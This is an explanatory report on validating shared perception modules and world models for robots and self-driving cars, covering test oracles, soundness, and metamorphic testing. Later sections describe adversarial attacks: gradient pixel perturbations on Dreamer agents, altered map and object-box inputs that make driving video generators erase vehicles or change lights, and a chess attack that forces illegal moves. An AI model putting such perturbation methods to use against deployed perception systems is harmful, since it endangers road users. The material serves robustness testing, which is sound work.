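# Testing Shared Perception Modules and World Models with Adversaries and Discriminators

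## Shared perception modules and world models

Robots, self-driving cars and other AI systems that act in the physical world usually consist of several trained parts. A *module* is a trained component with a defined input and output that other components call. A *perception module* turns sensor data into a description of a scene. For example, it might turn images from a car's cameras into a list of the vehicles in view, with their positions and speeds. The output can also be an internal representation, an array of numbers that other networks can use but people cannot read directly. A *world model* predicts the future state of the scene, usually from the recent past and a proposed action. A planner compares the predictions for many possible actions and chooses one.

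*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) lists six layers in a typical deployed system: an observation encoder, a dynamics model, components that predict rewards and the end of a task, an engine that runs the dynamics model several steps ahead, a policy that controls the machine, and a memory. In this report's terms, the observation encoder is the perception module and the dynamics model is the world model.

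A developer can train a separate perception module and world model for each job, or train one pair and use it for every job. Sharing saves data and computation, because a lorry's braking distance is the same whatever the prediction is for, but a fault in a shared module can affect every job. One proposal for making shared modules trustworthy is to search deliberately for inputs that make them fail, train a second network to flag bad outputs, and rely on the modules' varied use to expose other faults.

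### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented a design of this kind in February 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes its six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor signals. The world model fills in what perception could not supply and predicts how the world might plausibly change, either by itself or after a given series of actions. It has to allow for more than one future because a car approaching a junction, for example, may or may not stop at the sign.

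The actor proposes sequences of actions, and the cost module gives each predicted state a single number, where lower is better. One part of the cost is fixed and covers immediate harm, such as damage to the machine. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future values of the fixed part. A short-term memory holds the current and predicted states with their costs. The sixth module, the configurator, adjusts the others to the task.

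The configurator lets one set of modules do many jobs by setting them differently for each task. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* gives the example of an agent that needs something to drive in a nail. The configurator would set the perception module to detect heavy, solid objects, the actor to plan how to pick one up, and the cost module to calculate whether the object is near enough and easy to wield.

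Meta AI's 2022 sketch left open how to build and train the configurator, and suggested that training the world model might be the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). According to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, the company raised $1.03 billion in seed money for an approach that builds on the 2022 work. Researchers at Meta have also continued this line of research, and their papers show in detail how such modules learn.

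### Training on prediction

The training task is general and not tied to any particular job. The network learns to predict a hidden part of a recording from the rest. The hidden part is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the recordings. Researchers call this self-supervised learning.

LeCun's version, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels. A network that has to predict pixels must account for every leaf on a roadside tree, whereas one that predicts representations can leave such details out. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a JEPA on more than 1 million hours of internet video with this objective:

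$$\min_{\theta,\phi,\Delta_y}\ \lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ is a video clip and $x$ is the same clip with some patches missing. The encoder $E_\theta$ turns $x$ into a representation. The predictor $P_\phi$ takes that representation and a marker $\Delta_y$ for the positions of the missing patches, and predicts what the encoder would have produced for those patches. The double bars add up the absolute differences between prediction and target. The target comes from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a moving average of the first copy's weights. The operation "sg" (stop-gradient) keeps the training step from altering the target directly. Without such precautions, the encoder could make the predictions perfect by giving every video the same uninformative representation.

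After this stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder's weights and trained small task-specific networks on top of it. One classified movements in short clips from the Something-Something v2 benchmark with 77.3 percent accuracy. Another used the same perception module to anticipate people's next actions in kitchen videos, and scored 39.7 on recall-at-5, a measure of how often the right action is among the five best guesses.

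Internet video does not record what action a robot took, so a world model for planning needs a further training stage. Assran and colleagues trained a second network of 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It predicts the representation of the next frame from past frames, the robot's action and the position of its arm. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 12 robot platforms, with 15,022 hours of video and predictors of up to 8 billion parameters. The predictors all use the same frozen encoder.

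Half of the training loss compares each one-step prediction with the encoder's output for that step. For the other half, the model receives only the start of a recording and the full series of actions, and predicts the rest of the recording from its own earlier predictions. A planner uses a world model in this second way, so a small error at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

The world model is also limited by the perception module below it. Assran and colleagues point out that their planner depends on what the encoder captures. Zholus and colleagues found that their predictors improved steadily with size on the newer V-JEPA 2.1 encoder but not on V-JEPA 2.

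### How a planner uses the predictions

The planner that Zholus and colleagues built receives one image of the desired end state, which the encoder turns into features $z_g$. At every time step $t$ it searches for the series of $H$ actions whose predicted result lies closest to that goal:

$$a^{\star}_{t:t+H-1} = \arg\min_{a_{t:t+H-1}} \lVert \hat z_{t+H}(a_{t:t+H-1}) - z_g \rVert_1$$

The term $\hat z_{t+H}$ is the state that the world model predicts after $H$ steps. The search uses the cross-entropy method. It draws many random action sequences, runs the world model on each, keeps those with the best predicted results, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. At the next time step, the search starts again from fresh sensor data. LeCun's actor uses the same principle, but with a predicted cost instead of the distance to a goal image.

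The formula is not specific to any task, so the same encoder and world model can perform a different task when given a different goal image. Prediction errors still affect behaviour. In object-manipulation tasks, only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

### One driving model, four workloads

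Driving world models increasingly combine perception, prediction, planning and simulation, according to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026). The robotaxi company Waymo runs such a system. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single "Foundation Model", which Waymo calls a world model, behind three systems: a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator that trains and tests the Driver, and a Critic that looks for bad driving. One encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and representations. A second, slower component, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do, draw maps and generate paths for the car.

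The three systems run different networks built from the same foundation model. Waymo adapts that model to each task, which yields three sets of large "teacher" models, and then trains smaller "student" models from them because the teachers are too big for a car's computer or for simulation at scale. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains the consolidation: the field began with specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, and the collection became impossible to maintain as it grew. Waymo still rejects a single network that runs from pixels to steering, and keeps a separate layer in the car that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

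All of this is the company's own account, as is the description of the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator that Waymo (2026) introduced in February. It can produce camera and lidar data for scenes the cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, but The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

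Consider a simpler case. A company trains one driving world model, together with its perception module, and uses the pair unchanged for four jobs.

| Workload | Typical input | Output | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling recordings | Stored sensor data, mostly from ordinary trips | Objects and their paths, frame by frame | A wrong label enters the training data of later models |
| Simulating traffic | Scenes that engineers select or invent, and the test car's actions | The next moment of the scene | Engineers approve a car that practised in unrealistic traffic |
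| Planning manoeuvres | Live sensor data and candidate manoeuvres | The predicted result of each manoeuvre | A collision |
| Raising alarms | Live sensor data and the car's current path | A warning when the predicted future is dangerous | A missed hazard, or a needless emergency stop |

A *workload* is one kind of job for a module, with its own typical inputs and consequences of error. Workloads differ in their *distribution*, meaning which inputs occur and how often. For example, near-collisions are rare in stored recordings but common in simulators, which engineers build largely to study such events.

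Simulation also feeds the model's outputs back into the system. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a loop in which a driving policy plans a movement, the world model generates the resulting camera views, and the policy reacts to them. Interaction errors can build up as the loop repeats, and a test on fixed recordings does not capture them. Parmar distinguishes world models that feed directly into a machine's decisions from general-purpose ones whose output goes to people or other software, and assigns each group different risks. The company's driving model belongs to both groups.

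*Adversarial testing* means deliberately searching for inputs that make a module fail, rather than sampling inputs at random. A test program might vary the light, the road layout and the movements of other cars until the driving model predicts that a lorry will pass through a crash barrier. A *discriminator* is a network that learns to tell two classes of outputs apart. Here the classes are valid and invalid predictions, by whatever standard the developers adopt, and the discriminator flags the invalid ones.

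### Drexler's case for composed systems

The safety argument for reusable components is older than these systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) expected broad ability to come from many narrower services that developers build separately and then combine. He called the result comprehensive AI services, and he opposed the common picture of advanced AI as one agent that rewrites and improves itself. In his example, a self-driving car with a conversational interface would contain separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and the interpretation of meaning.

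This structure lets developers test each component by itself and then test the whole system. They can also reuse a stable, well-tested component for vision or motion planning in a new product. Drexler thought component tests would be easier to interpret, because a component that only predicts has no goals of its own that might lead it to deceive the testers.

He also argued that a component learns more from wide use than from any single application. A model trained only on roads may fail to predict a child running after a ball, which is rare on roads and common on playgrounds. Experience from both places would give the car a better model of children.

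Drexler quantified the benefit for a large fleet of $N$ cars that run the same software and send their experience to one development centre. The fleet collects a given amount of experience in $1/N$ of the time a single car would need. If developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the probability that any particular car will encounter a given error is at most $1/N$, or one in a thousand for a fleet of a thousand. This bound applies to one error at a time, and it holds only if somebody notices the error and the repair reaches the other cars before they encounter it too.

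Drexler did not expect developers to find every fault in their own work. He pointed to ordinary engineering practice, in which teams compare competing proposals, submit designs to outside review and appoint a "red team" to attack them. These practices all depend on testers who are independent of the builders, and he thought a world of many separate AI services would naturally supply them. Waymo's Critic, by comparison, is derived from the same foundation model as the Driver it grades. Drexler wrote that the whole scheme would mitigate but not solve the problem of controlling a general, self-directed AI. He also warned that coupled services might together begin to behave like an agent that nobody had designed.

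### The argument for shared modules

These ideas lead to a three-premise argument about a shared perception module and world model. The argument is a reconstruction, since none of the works above contains all of it. Most of the first premise and the demand for independent, adversarial testers come from Drexler, and the use of a discriminator comes from machine-learning practice.

1. Varied use exposes faults, and one repair serves every user.
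2. An adversary can find most of the failures that remain.
3. A discriminator flags most of the failures that get through.

Conclusion: the remaining risk is low in every workload.

Under the first premise, the labelling team might run the driving model on recordings from streets beside playgrounds and notice that it loses track of children who run after balls. Engineers then retrain the model, and the corrected version goes to the planner, the simulator and the alarm, although the problem had not yet appeared in any of them. The second premise covers faults that no workload has revealed. A test program searches for them, and engineers repair what it finds. Under the third premise, a discriminator checks the model's predictions during use, and when it flags one, the car can slow down or the labelling team can look at the frame themselves.

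To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the model still fails on one input in 10,000 after ordinary use and repair. An adversary finds 90% of these failures, weighted by how often they occur, and engineers repair them, leaving one failure in 100,000 inputs. The discriminator flags 90% of the remaining failures, so one failure in a million inputs goes unnoticed. This assumes that the starting failure rate and both 90% shares are the same for labelling, simulation, planning and alarms.

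## What makes an output invalid

The invented failure rates above depend on a standard for what counts as a failure. A *test oracle* is the means of deciding whether an output meets that standard: a rule book, a simulator, a later recording or a person. Software testers call it the *oracle problem* when no oracle exists, or when the only one is too slow or expensive to use on many outputs. Developers of a perception module or world model can choose among at least five standards, which need different oracles.

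| An output is invalid if it... | Example | Test oracle | No oracle exists when... |
|---|---|---|---|
| breaks a known rule | A route uses a street that the map does not contain | The rule book or map | nobody has written down the rules |
| disagrees with what then happened | The model predicts that a car will stop, and it drives on | A later recording | the predicted situation never took place |
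| is physically impossible | A lorry passes through a crash barrier | Physical laws, or a simulator built on them | the outcome depends on unmeasured quantities, or nobody can interpret the output |
| contradicts the module's other outputs | A two-second prediction and two successive one-second predictions put a car in different places | A program that compares the outputs | no known relation connects the outputs |
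| is unfit for a particular use | A position is a metre off, which is harmless in a traffic count and dangerous in a lane change | A stated tolerance, or the results of the job itself | nobody has stated the use, or a real trial is too dangerous |

### Where the oracles run out

Unlike the complete rules of chess, traffic law is a poor test of whether a prediction is valid. Drivers run red lights, so a world model that predicts this may well be right. But traffic law can still be used to check the path a self-driving car plans for itself, as Waymo's separate checking layer does.

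A recording covers only the action that the car took. If a planner compares twenty manoeuvres and carries out one, we can use the recording to check only one of the twenty predictions. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulators that invent scenes have no recordings to compare them with, and that these simulators usually learn from logs of human driving. They therefore have the least evidence about manoeuvres that people rarely make, and a driving policy under test may choose those manoeuvres.

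An output is invalid if it clearly breaks a physical law, for example by putting two solid vehicles in the same place. Other cases are harder to judge because they depend on tyre grip or a lorry's load, which a camera does not measure. If a world model predicts an internal representation, testers must convert it into positions and speeds before checking it, and the conversion can introduce errors. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, regard standard, automated measures of physical violations as a prerequisite for progress at scale.

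A world model can generate more realistic video and still be less fit for its intended use. Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving world models, Vista and Epona, as simulators for testing driving policies. Each model generated a video from a commanded manoeuvre, and a separate network estimated which manoeuvre the video showed. Vista's videos were closer to real footage on the usual measure, Fréchet video distance (151.3 against Epona's 159.4, where lower is better). But Vista carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 33 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for Epona and 12.5 percent by chance. The average error in the car's path stayed within 1.8 metres, half a lane, for 1.6 seconds with Vista and 3.2 seconds with Epona.

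A developer could reasonably prefer Vista for making attractive videos, but testing a driving policy requires a car that obeys commands. Even Epona's better score does not establish that a policy that drives safely in the simulator will also do so on a road. Oefinger and colleagues require a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes to establish that. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) likewise treats an agent's real-world performance as the best test of the world model that trained it, but notes that this test reveals little about which part failed.

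### When average error rewards the impossible

Agreement with recordings can be misleading when more than one future is possible and developers average the errors, even though it looks like the most objective of the five standards.

Suppose a barrier divides a road, and each car passes it on the right or on the left with equal chance. Call the car's final position +1 on the right and −1 on the left. Position 0 is inside the barrier. If a world model must predict a single position $p$, its expected squared error is

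$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p-1)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(p+1)^2=p^2+1.$$

Predicting 0 gives an expected error of 1. Predicting +1 gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2, and the same holds for −1. A team that ranks models by this score will choose the one that predicts 0, which puts every car inside the barrier.

Absolute error, which Assran and colleagues use in training, does not solve the problem. For every $p$ between −1 and +1, the expected absolute error is exactly 1, so the impossible position scores as well as the real ones. (Their model compares representations instead of positions, and it is harder to know what the midpoint between two representations would depict.)

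A model can avoid this problem by assigning a probability of one half to +1 and one half to −1. Developers then need a score that rewards correct probabilities, such as the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real outcome. If they instead draw one position from the model's probabilities and score it with squared error, the expected error is 2 again, and the impossible prediction scores better.

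The number 0 is also a correct output if it stands for the average position of many cars. Developers therefore have to specify what an output stands for before they can call it invalid.

### Typical outputs and valid outputs

It is tempting to treat an output as valid if it resembles what usually happens. Two cases show why this fails.

In the first case, a wheel comes off a lorry and rolls across three lanes of a motorway, and the world model predicts a path that matches the recording and obeys physics. The prediction may still be unlike anything in the training data, so a typicality test would reject it.

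In the second, a car slows down as it approaches a stop sign. The model predicts that it will stop, as nearly all such cars do, but the driver goes through. The prediction is typical and physically possible, but false. It is invalid if the model is supposed to predict what will happen, but not if it only has to predict something that could happen. If the model had given a 90 percent probability of stopping, this one driver would not refute it. Developers would have to collect many 90 percent predictions and check that about nine in ten of those cars stopped.

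In chess, validity is distinct from quality because a legal move can still be bad. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained networks to continue written records of chess games. They note that a network trained only to predict the next move in high-quality games cannot distinguish illegal moves from legal but bad ones, since both are absent from its data. They therefore trained some of their networks to assign equal probability to every legal move.

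### Soundness

Balogh and Jelasity also give a formal definition of a model that never breaks the rules. Let $s$ be a sequence of actions, such as the moves of a game so far, and let $W(s)$ be the set of actions that the rules allow next. A sequence is valid if the rules allowed each of its actions at the time. The model $M$ assigns a probability to every possible next action, and a decoding policy $m$ uses those probabilities to choose one, for instance the most probable. The model with its policy is *sound* if

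$$m(s)\in W(s)\quad\text{for every valid } s \text{ with } W(s)\neq\varnothing.$$

In words, whenever a valid sequence can continue, the model's chosen next step is among the valid continuations.

A single counterexample disproves soundness, however rare the sequence that leads to it, so soundness is much stricter than accuracy. On test games, the models that Balogh and Jelasity trained on their largest datasets chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time, but deliberate attacks showed that none of the 24 models they trained was sound.

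The definition applies to a model together with a decoding policy, so a network may be sound when it always picks the most probable action and unsound when it samples at random. Two workloads that share a network but decode its output differently could therefore get different verdicts. The definition also requires $W$, the full set of valid continuations. A short program can list them in chess, but in driving $W$ would contain everything that could happen in the next moment, and nobody has such a list.

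### Completeness, and what samples can teach

A model is *complete* if it can produce every valid continuation. A sound model may not be complete. A chess program that always plays the first legal move on an alphabetical list is sound but incomplete, because it never plays any of the other legal moves. Likewise, if "valid" means "could happen", a world model that always predicts an uneventful stop at the junction may be sound there, but a planner that relies on it will never prepare for a driver who doesn't stop.

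Balogh and Jelasity cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 work to say that no method can, in general, learn from samples to be both sound and complete. They cite Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) to say that soundness alone is possible in theory under reasonable assumptions. Both results concern a game in which an adversary secretly picks a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a known and possibly infinite list of candidates. The adversary then reveals the language's strings one by one, so that each eventually appears. The learner never sees an invalid string and gets no feedback on whether its answers are right.

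In Gold's version, the learner must name the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use sets of integers to illustrate why this can fail. The candidates include "all integers" and "all integers from $a$ upwards" for every $a$. The adversary reveals numbers from −1 upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 upwards", then reveals −2 and continues until the learner guesses "all integers from −2 upwards", and so on. If the learner eventually makes the expected guess at every stage, it keeps changing its guess forever and never settles on the true answer, "all integers". If at some stage it never makes the expected guess, the adversary can make the set it failed to guess the true answer, so the learner is wrong.

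In the version by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, the learner only has to produce new strings that belong to the language. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidates, meaning that all its outputs are valid after some finite step. In the integer game, the learner can name larger and larger numbers without ever knowing where the set begins. However, the algorithm may lose breadth, producing strings from an ever narrower part of the language.

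The theorem gives developers only limited reassurance. It guarantees that a safe step exists, but in general gives no way to tell when the learner has reached it. The algorithm can also check any string against any candidate on the list, which a neural network trained on recordings cannot do. The basic theorem lets the learner choose what to produce, whereas soundness requires a valid next step after *every* valid beginning.

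Kleinberg and Mullainathan treat that harder task separately, by letting the adversary supply a prompt that the learner must complete. Their algorithm succeeds in the limit if every candidate language contains arbitrarily long completions of each prompt. But no fixed number of samples is enough, even with only two candidates. Suppose both languages contain every string that starts with *a*. One also contains the odd-length strings that start with *b*, and the other contains the even-length ones. After a million examples that start with *a*, the learner still has no basis for completing the prompt *b*. A driving model trained on a million recordings of dry roads is in a similar position when it has to predict how a car moves on ice.

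In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) studied examples drawn at random rather than chosen by an adversary. They showed that for most collections of languages, a large class of generators, including next-token predictors, cannot achieve both validity and full breadth if they see only valid examples. With examples of invalid strings as well, a generator can achieve both for any countable collection. Labeling those invalid examples requires an oracle, which driving often lacks.

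### Accurate next steps and an incoherent map

The finding that a model can have serious faults even when its next steps are near-perfect comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper's simplest example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

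In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues took pick-up and drop-off points from real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers to predict each turn. They built three training sets: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with altered street lengths ("noisy" paths), and random walks. The map determined whether any given turn was valid.

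In addition to the next-turn check, two tests cover longer continuations. The *compression* test takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead. A model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both, where accepting a continuation means giving every turn in it a probability above 1 percent. The *distinction* test takes routes that lead to different situations. The model's precision is the share of the differences between its accepted continuations that are real, and its recall is the share of the real differences that it reproduces.

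| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores for the next turn round up to 1.00, but no model was perfect. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The faults also affected the models' ability to complete journeys. The shortest-path model completed 99 percent of its journeys validly, but only 66 percent when the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and 6 percent when they replaced 10 percent. The random-walk model still completed 51 percent validly when they replaced 75 percent of its turns.

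*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, tested a transformer trained to predict planetary orbits. It predicted them accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force at each point. Its force predictions were poor, and the law of gravity they implied was nonsensical and changed from one sample of data to another. The group's models of the board game Othello tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both, which helps to explain how a model can confuse two situations and still choose a legal next step.

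Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since challenged the interpretation of the taxi results. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the random-walk model's internal activity, with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. Altering that activity made the model choose turns as if the taxi were somewhere else, so the model was using the information. The model's map was largely faithful, and its errors came from failing to track the taxi's position, especially late in a journey with the destination still far away. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

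The compression test also has a weakness. In 146 inspected pairs of routes, the model's internal activity always indicated the correct shared intersection, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. They failed because of difficult continuations, not because the model misidentified where the two routes had ended. The original conclusion has stronger support for the other two models. Only 12.7 percent of intersections met the same 90 percent threshold for the shortest-paths model, and 17.1 percent did for the noisy-paths model.

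An illegal turn is an invalid output whichever explanation is right, but the repair depends on the cause. Engineers who concluded from the reconstructed map that the random-walk model had learned the wrong streets would try to fix a part that works.

### Relations between outputs as a substitute

The compression test needs the street map to find two routes that meet. It then compares the model's outputs only with each other. Developers can use the same idea when they do not know the correct output but know how two outputs should be related. Software testers call this metamorphic testing.

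Mirror symmetry is one such relation. Let $T$ flip a scene from left to right, together with any steering command, and let $f$ be the world model. Then the model should satisfy

$$f(T(x)) = T(f(x)).$$

A test program runs the model on a recording and on its mirror image, flips one of the predictions back, and measures the difference. The test doesn't require knowing where the car really went. Vista followed commands for left and right curves with unequal success, which hints at a broken mirror relation, but Oefinger and colleagues compared averages over different clips and did not test mirrored pairs.

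Many other relations can be used as tests. Braking harder from the same speed on the same road should not lengthen the stopping distance, and repainting a parked car should not change its position. But each relation must be true of the world. The mirror image of a British street shows cars driving on the right past back-to-front road signs, so a model that fails on this image may still work on every street in Britain.

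If a relation fails, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but the test does not identify which. Both outputs may also be wrong in matching ways, so that the relation still holds. A world model that lets lorries pass through barriers will probably do the same in the mirror image, and a perception module that always reports an empty road will always satisfy the mirror relation. To guard against this, the 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues measures both whether a model makes the same predictions for inputs in the same state and whether its predictions differ when the states differ.

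A relation can even pass a wrong prediction and fail a realistic one, as it does on the divided road. If the scene is perfectly symmetrical, its mirror image is the same scene, so a single predicted position passes the mirror test only if it equals its own reflection. The only such position is 0, which is inside the barrier. A model that predicts +1 fails, although half of the cars really go there. The correct probabilities, one half on each side, satisfy the relation, so the test program should compare the model's probabilities or a large number of random draws instead of single predictions.

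## Searching for inputs that make a module fail

Once testers have a standard for invalid outputs, they can treat the search for failures as an optimisation problem. Let $X$ be the set of allowed inputs, and let $R(x)$ measure how badly the module errs on input $x$. The testers look for

$$x^{\star}=\arg\max_{x\in X}R(x)$$

but can evaluate $R$ only $B$ times. This limit is the *query budget*. It matters for world models because one evaluation can take a complete simulated run, in which a program compares the model's forecast with what the simulator does next.

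Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A driving scene with ten variables, each with ten possible values, has ten billion versions. Casper (2024) says in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* that developers of language models also cannot check every input, so they search with heuristics, and some unforeseen failures remain.

The simplest method is random sampling. If the module fails on a share $p$ of the allowed inputs, $B$ independent draws include at least one failure with probability $1-(1-p)^B$. If it fails on one input in 10,000, the probability of finding a failure in 1,000 draws is about 10 percent. Adversarial testing improves the odds by using the module's internal workings, or the results of earlier queries, to choose the next input.

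### The allowed set and the meaning of a failure

The same error can mean very different things depending on which inputs the testers allow.

| Allowed inputs | Example | What a failure establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to sensor data | Each pixel of a camera image may become slightly lighter or darker | Somebody who can alter the image can cause the error |
| Small changes to conditioning inputs | The map or the list of nearby vehicles may shift slightly | Somebody who can alter these inputs can cause the error |
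| Legal action sequences | Any series of legal chess moves | The module can fail although everybody else follows the rules |
| Ordinary starting conditions | Any arrangement of a robot and a block that the simulator accepts | The module can fail without any tampering |

A *valid input* is one that the environment can produce or its rules allow, however rare it is. Suppose a driving model fails to detect a pedestrian whenever she stands beside a red van. That scene is a valid input, and the model can fail this way on ordinary streets. If the failure instead requires a precise pattern of changes across thousands of pixels, the input is usually not valid, and the developers have a security problem.

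### Following the gradient

A tester who has the module's weights can calculate how much the error would rise if any one pixel became slightly brighter. These slopes together form the gradient, $\nabla_x R(x)$. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced for image classifiers more than a decade ago, uses the gradient once:

1. Run the module on an image and calculate $R$.
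2. Calculate the slope for every pixel.
3. Brighten each pixel with a positive slope by a fixed amount $\epsilon$, and darken each pixel with a negative slope by the same amount.

Projected gradient descent repeats the procedure with a smaller step $\alpha$:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\!\left(x^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x R(x^k))\right)$$

The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ trims any change larger than $\epsilon$. Repeating the step usually finds worse errors because the slopes change as the image changes.

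Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and changing any one of them by $\epsilon$ moves the output by $0.01\epsilon$. If every change pushes the output in the same direction, the total is $100\epsilon$. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total is typically only about $\epsilon$.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in four agents based on Dreamer. A Dreamer agent turns camera images into an internal state, predicts how that state will change, and learns its behaviour from the predictions. The agents performed ten simulated robotic manipulation tasks and ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing and walking. The attacks altered the images during evaluation but did not change the tasks or the agents' weights.

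Zhang and colleagues averaged performance over a range of values of $\epsilon$ and expressed it as a fraction of the maximum score. R2-Dreamer, the most robust agent on average, succeeded in 98 percent of manipulation runs with clean images. On the manipulation tasks, its averaged score was 0.87 under random noise and 0.47 under the most damaging attack. On the control tasks, the corresponding averages were 0.82 and 0.35.

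The choice of $R$ also mattered. Zhang and colleagues tried five objectives on 80 combinations of agent and task. Lowering the agent's estimate of its future reward did the most damage in 32 cases, and making its choice of action more random did so in 28. Two other objectives, which targeted the world model more directly by distorting its internal state or making that state disagree with the model's forecast, did the most damage in only four cases each. Testers who maximise only the world model's error can therefore miss the images that most harm the task.

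The timing of the alterations had a large effect. On four control tasks, R2-Dreamer's score, averaged over the five attacks and random noise, was 0.58 with every frame altered, 0.75 with only the first half of a run altered, 0.81 with only the second half altered, and 0.94 with only every fourth frame altered. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the halves to the agent's memory, which carries early errors forward. However, an early mistake can also leave a pole on the floor or an arm in the wrong place, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

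Simple defences such as JPEG compression recovered part of the lost performance, but they recovered much less when the attack took the defence into account. Testers should therefore rerun the search after adding a defence. The agents in this study had 12 million parameters, compared with 300 million in Assran and colleagues' predictor, and ran only in simulation, so the scores are a poor guide to how large pretrained image encoders would perform.

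### Altered maps and object boxes

World models that generate driving video often take inputs besides images, such as a map of the lanes or a set of three-dimensional boxes marking where other vehicles are. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) showed that small changes to the internal representations of these inputs can alter the video, for example by turning a green traffic light red or making a vehicle disappear. The method also uses gradients and requires full access to the model.

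The altered videos scored almost as well as clean ones on standard measures of image quality, so a quality check would probably miss the changes. Human raters judged the strongest version of the attack successful in 55 percent of videos, compared with 30 percent when GPT-5 applied the same criteria. The main results don't show how often unaltered videos met those criteria, so it is unclear how many of these faults the generator would have produced anyway.

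The errors also affected systems that learned from the videos. An object detector's mean average precision was 31.7 when Guo and colleagues added clean videos to its training data and 30.4 when they added altered ones. The drop is small, but it matters for the driving company's labelling and simulation workloads because their outputs are used to train other models. The experiment measured the effect of tampering, not of ordinary mistakes in a map.

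### Attacks with legal chess moves

Chess moves are discrete, so an attack cannot change one by a small $\epsilon$. Balogh and Jelasity instead had an attack program play White against each of their models. The program could make only legal moves, and the model, playing Black, always chose its most probable reply. An attack succeeded if the model made an illegal move or declared the game over when it was not.

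The 24 models came from six sets of training games and four training methods. Three sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish against other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Each model learned either to predict the next part of a recorded move or to give equal probability to all legal options. Half the models also learned to report the position of every piece.

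For each model, Balogh and Jelasity took 1,000 openings of ten moves from its training games and let the program continue from there. In its strongest form, the program scored every legal move $a$ by the most probable illegal reply:

$$f(a)=\max_{b\notin W(sa)}M(b\mid sa)$$

Here $sa$ is the game so far followed by White's move $a$, and $b$ is a possible reply. The program played the move with the highest score, waited for the model's reply, and repeated the calculation. It looked only one reply ahead. It needed the rules of chess and the model's probabilities, but no gradients.

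The results below are for the model that learned to predict the next part of a move from 10 million random games.

| How White chose its moves | Games with a failure | Illegal move | False ending | Average length after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The legal move the model thought most likely | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% | 47 moves |
| At random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 107 moves |
| The legal move the model thought least likely | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 97 moves |
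| The move that most confused a board-state probe | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% | 44 moves |
| The move that made an illegal reply most probable | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 52 moves |

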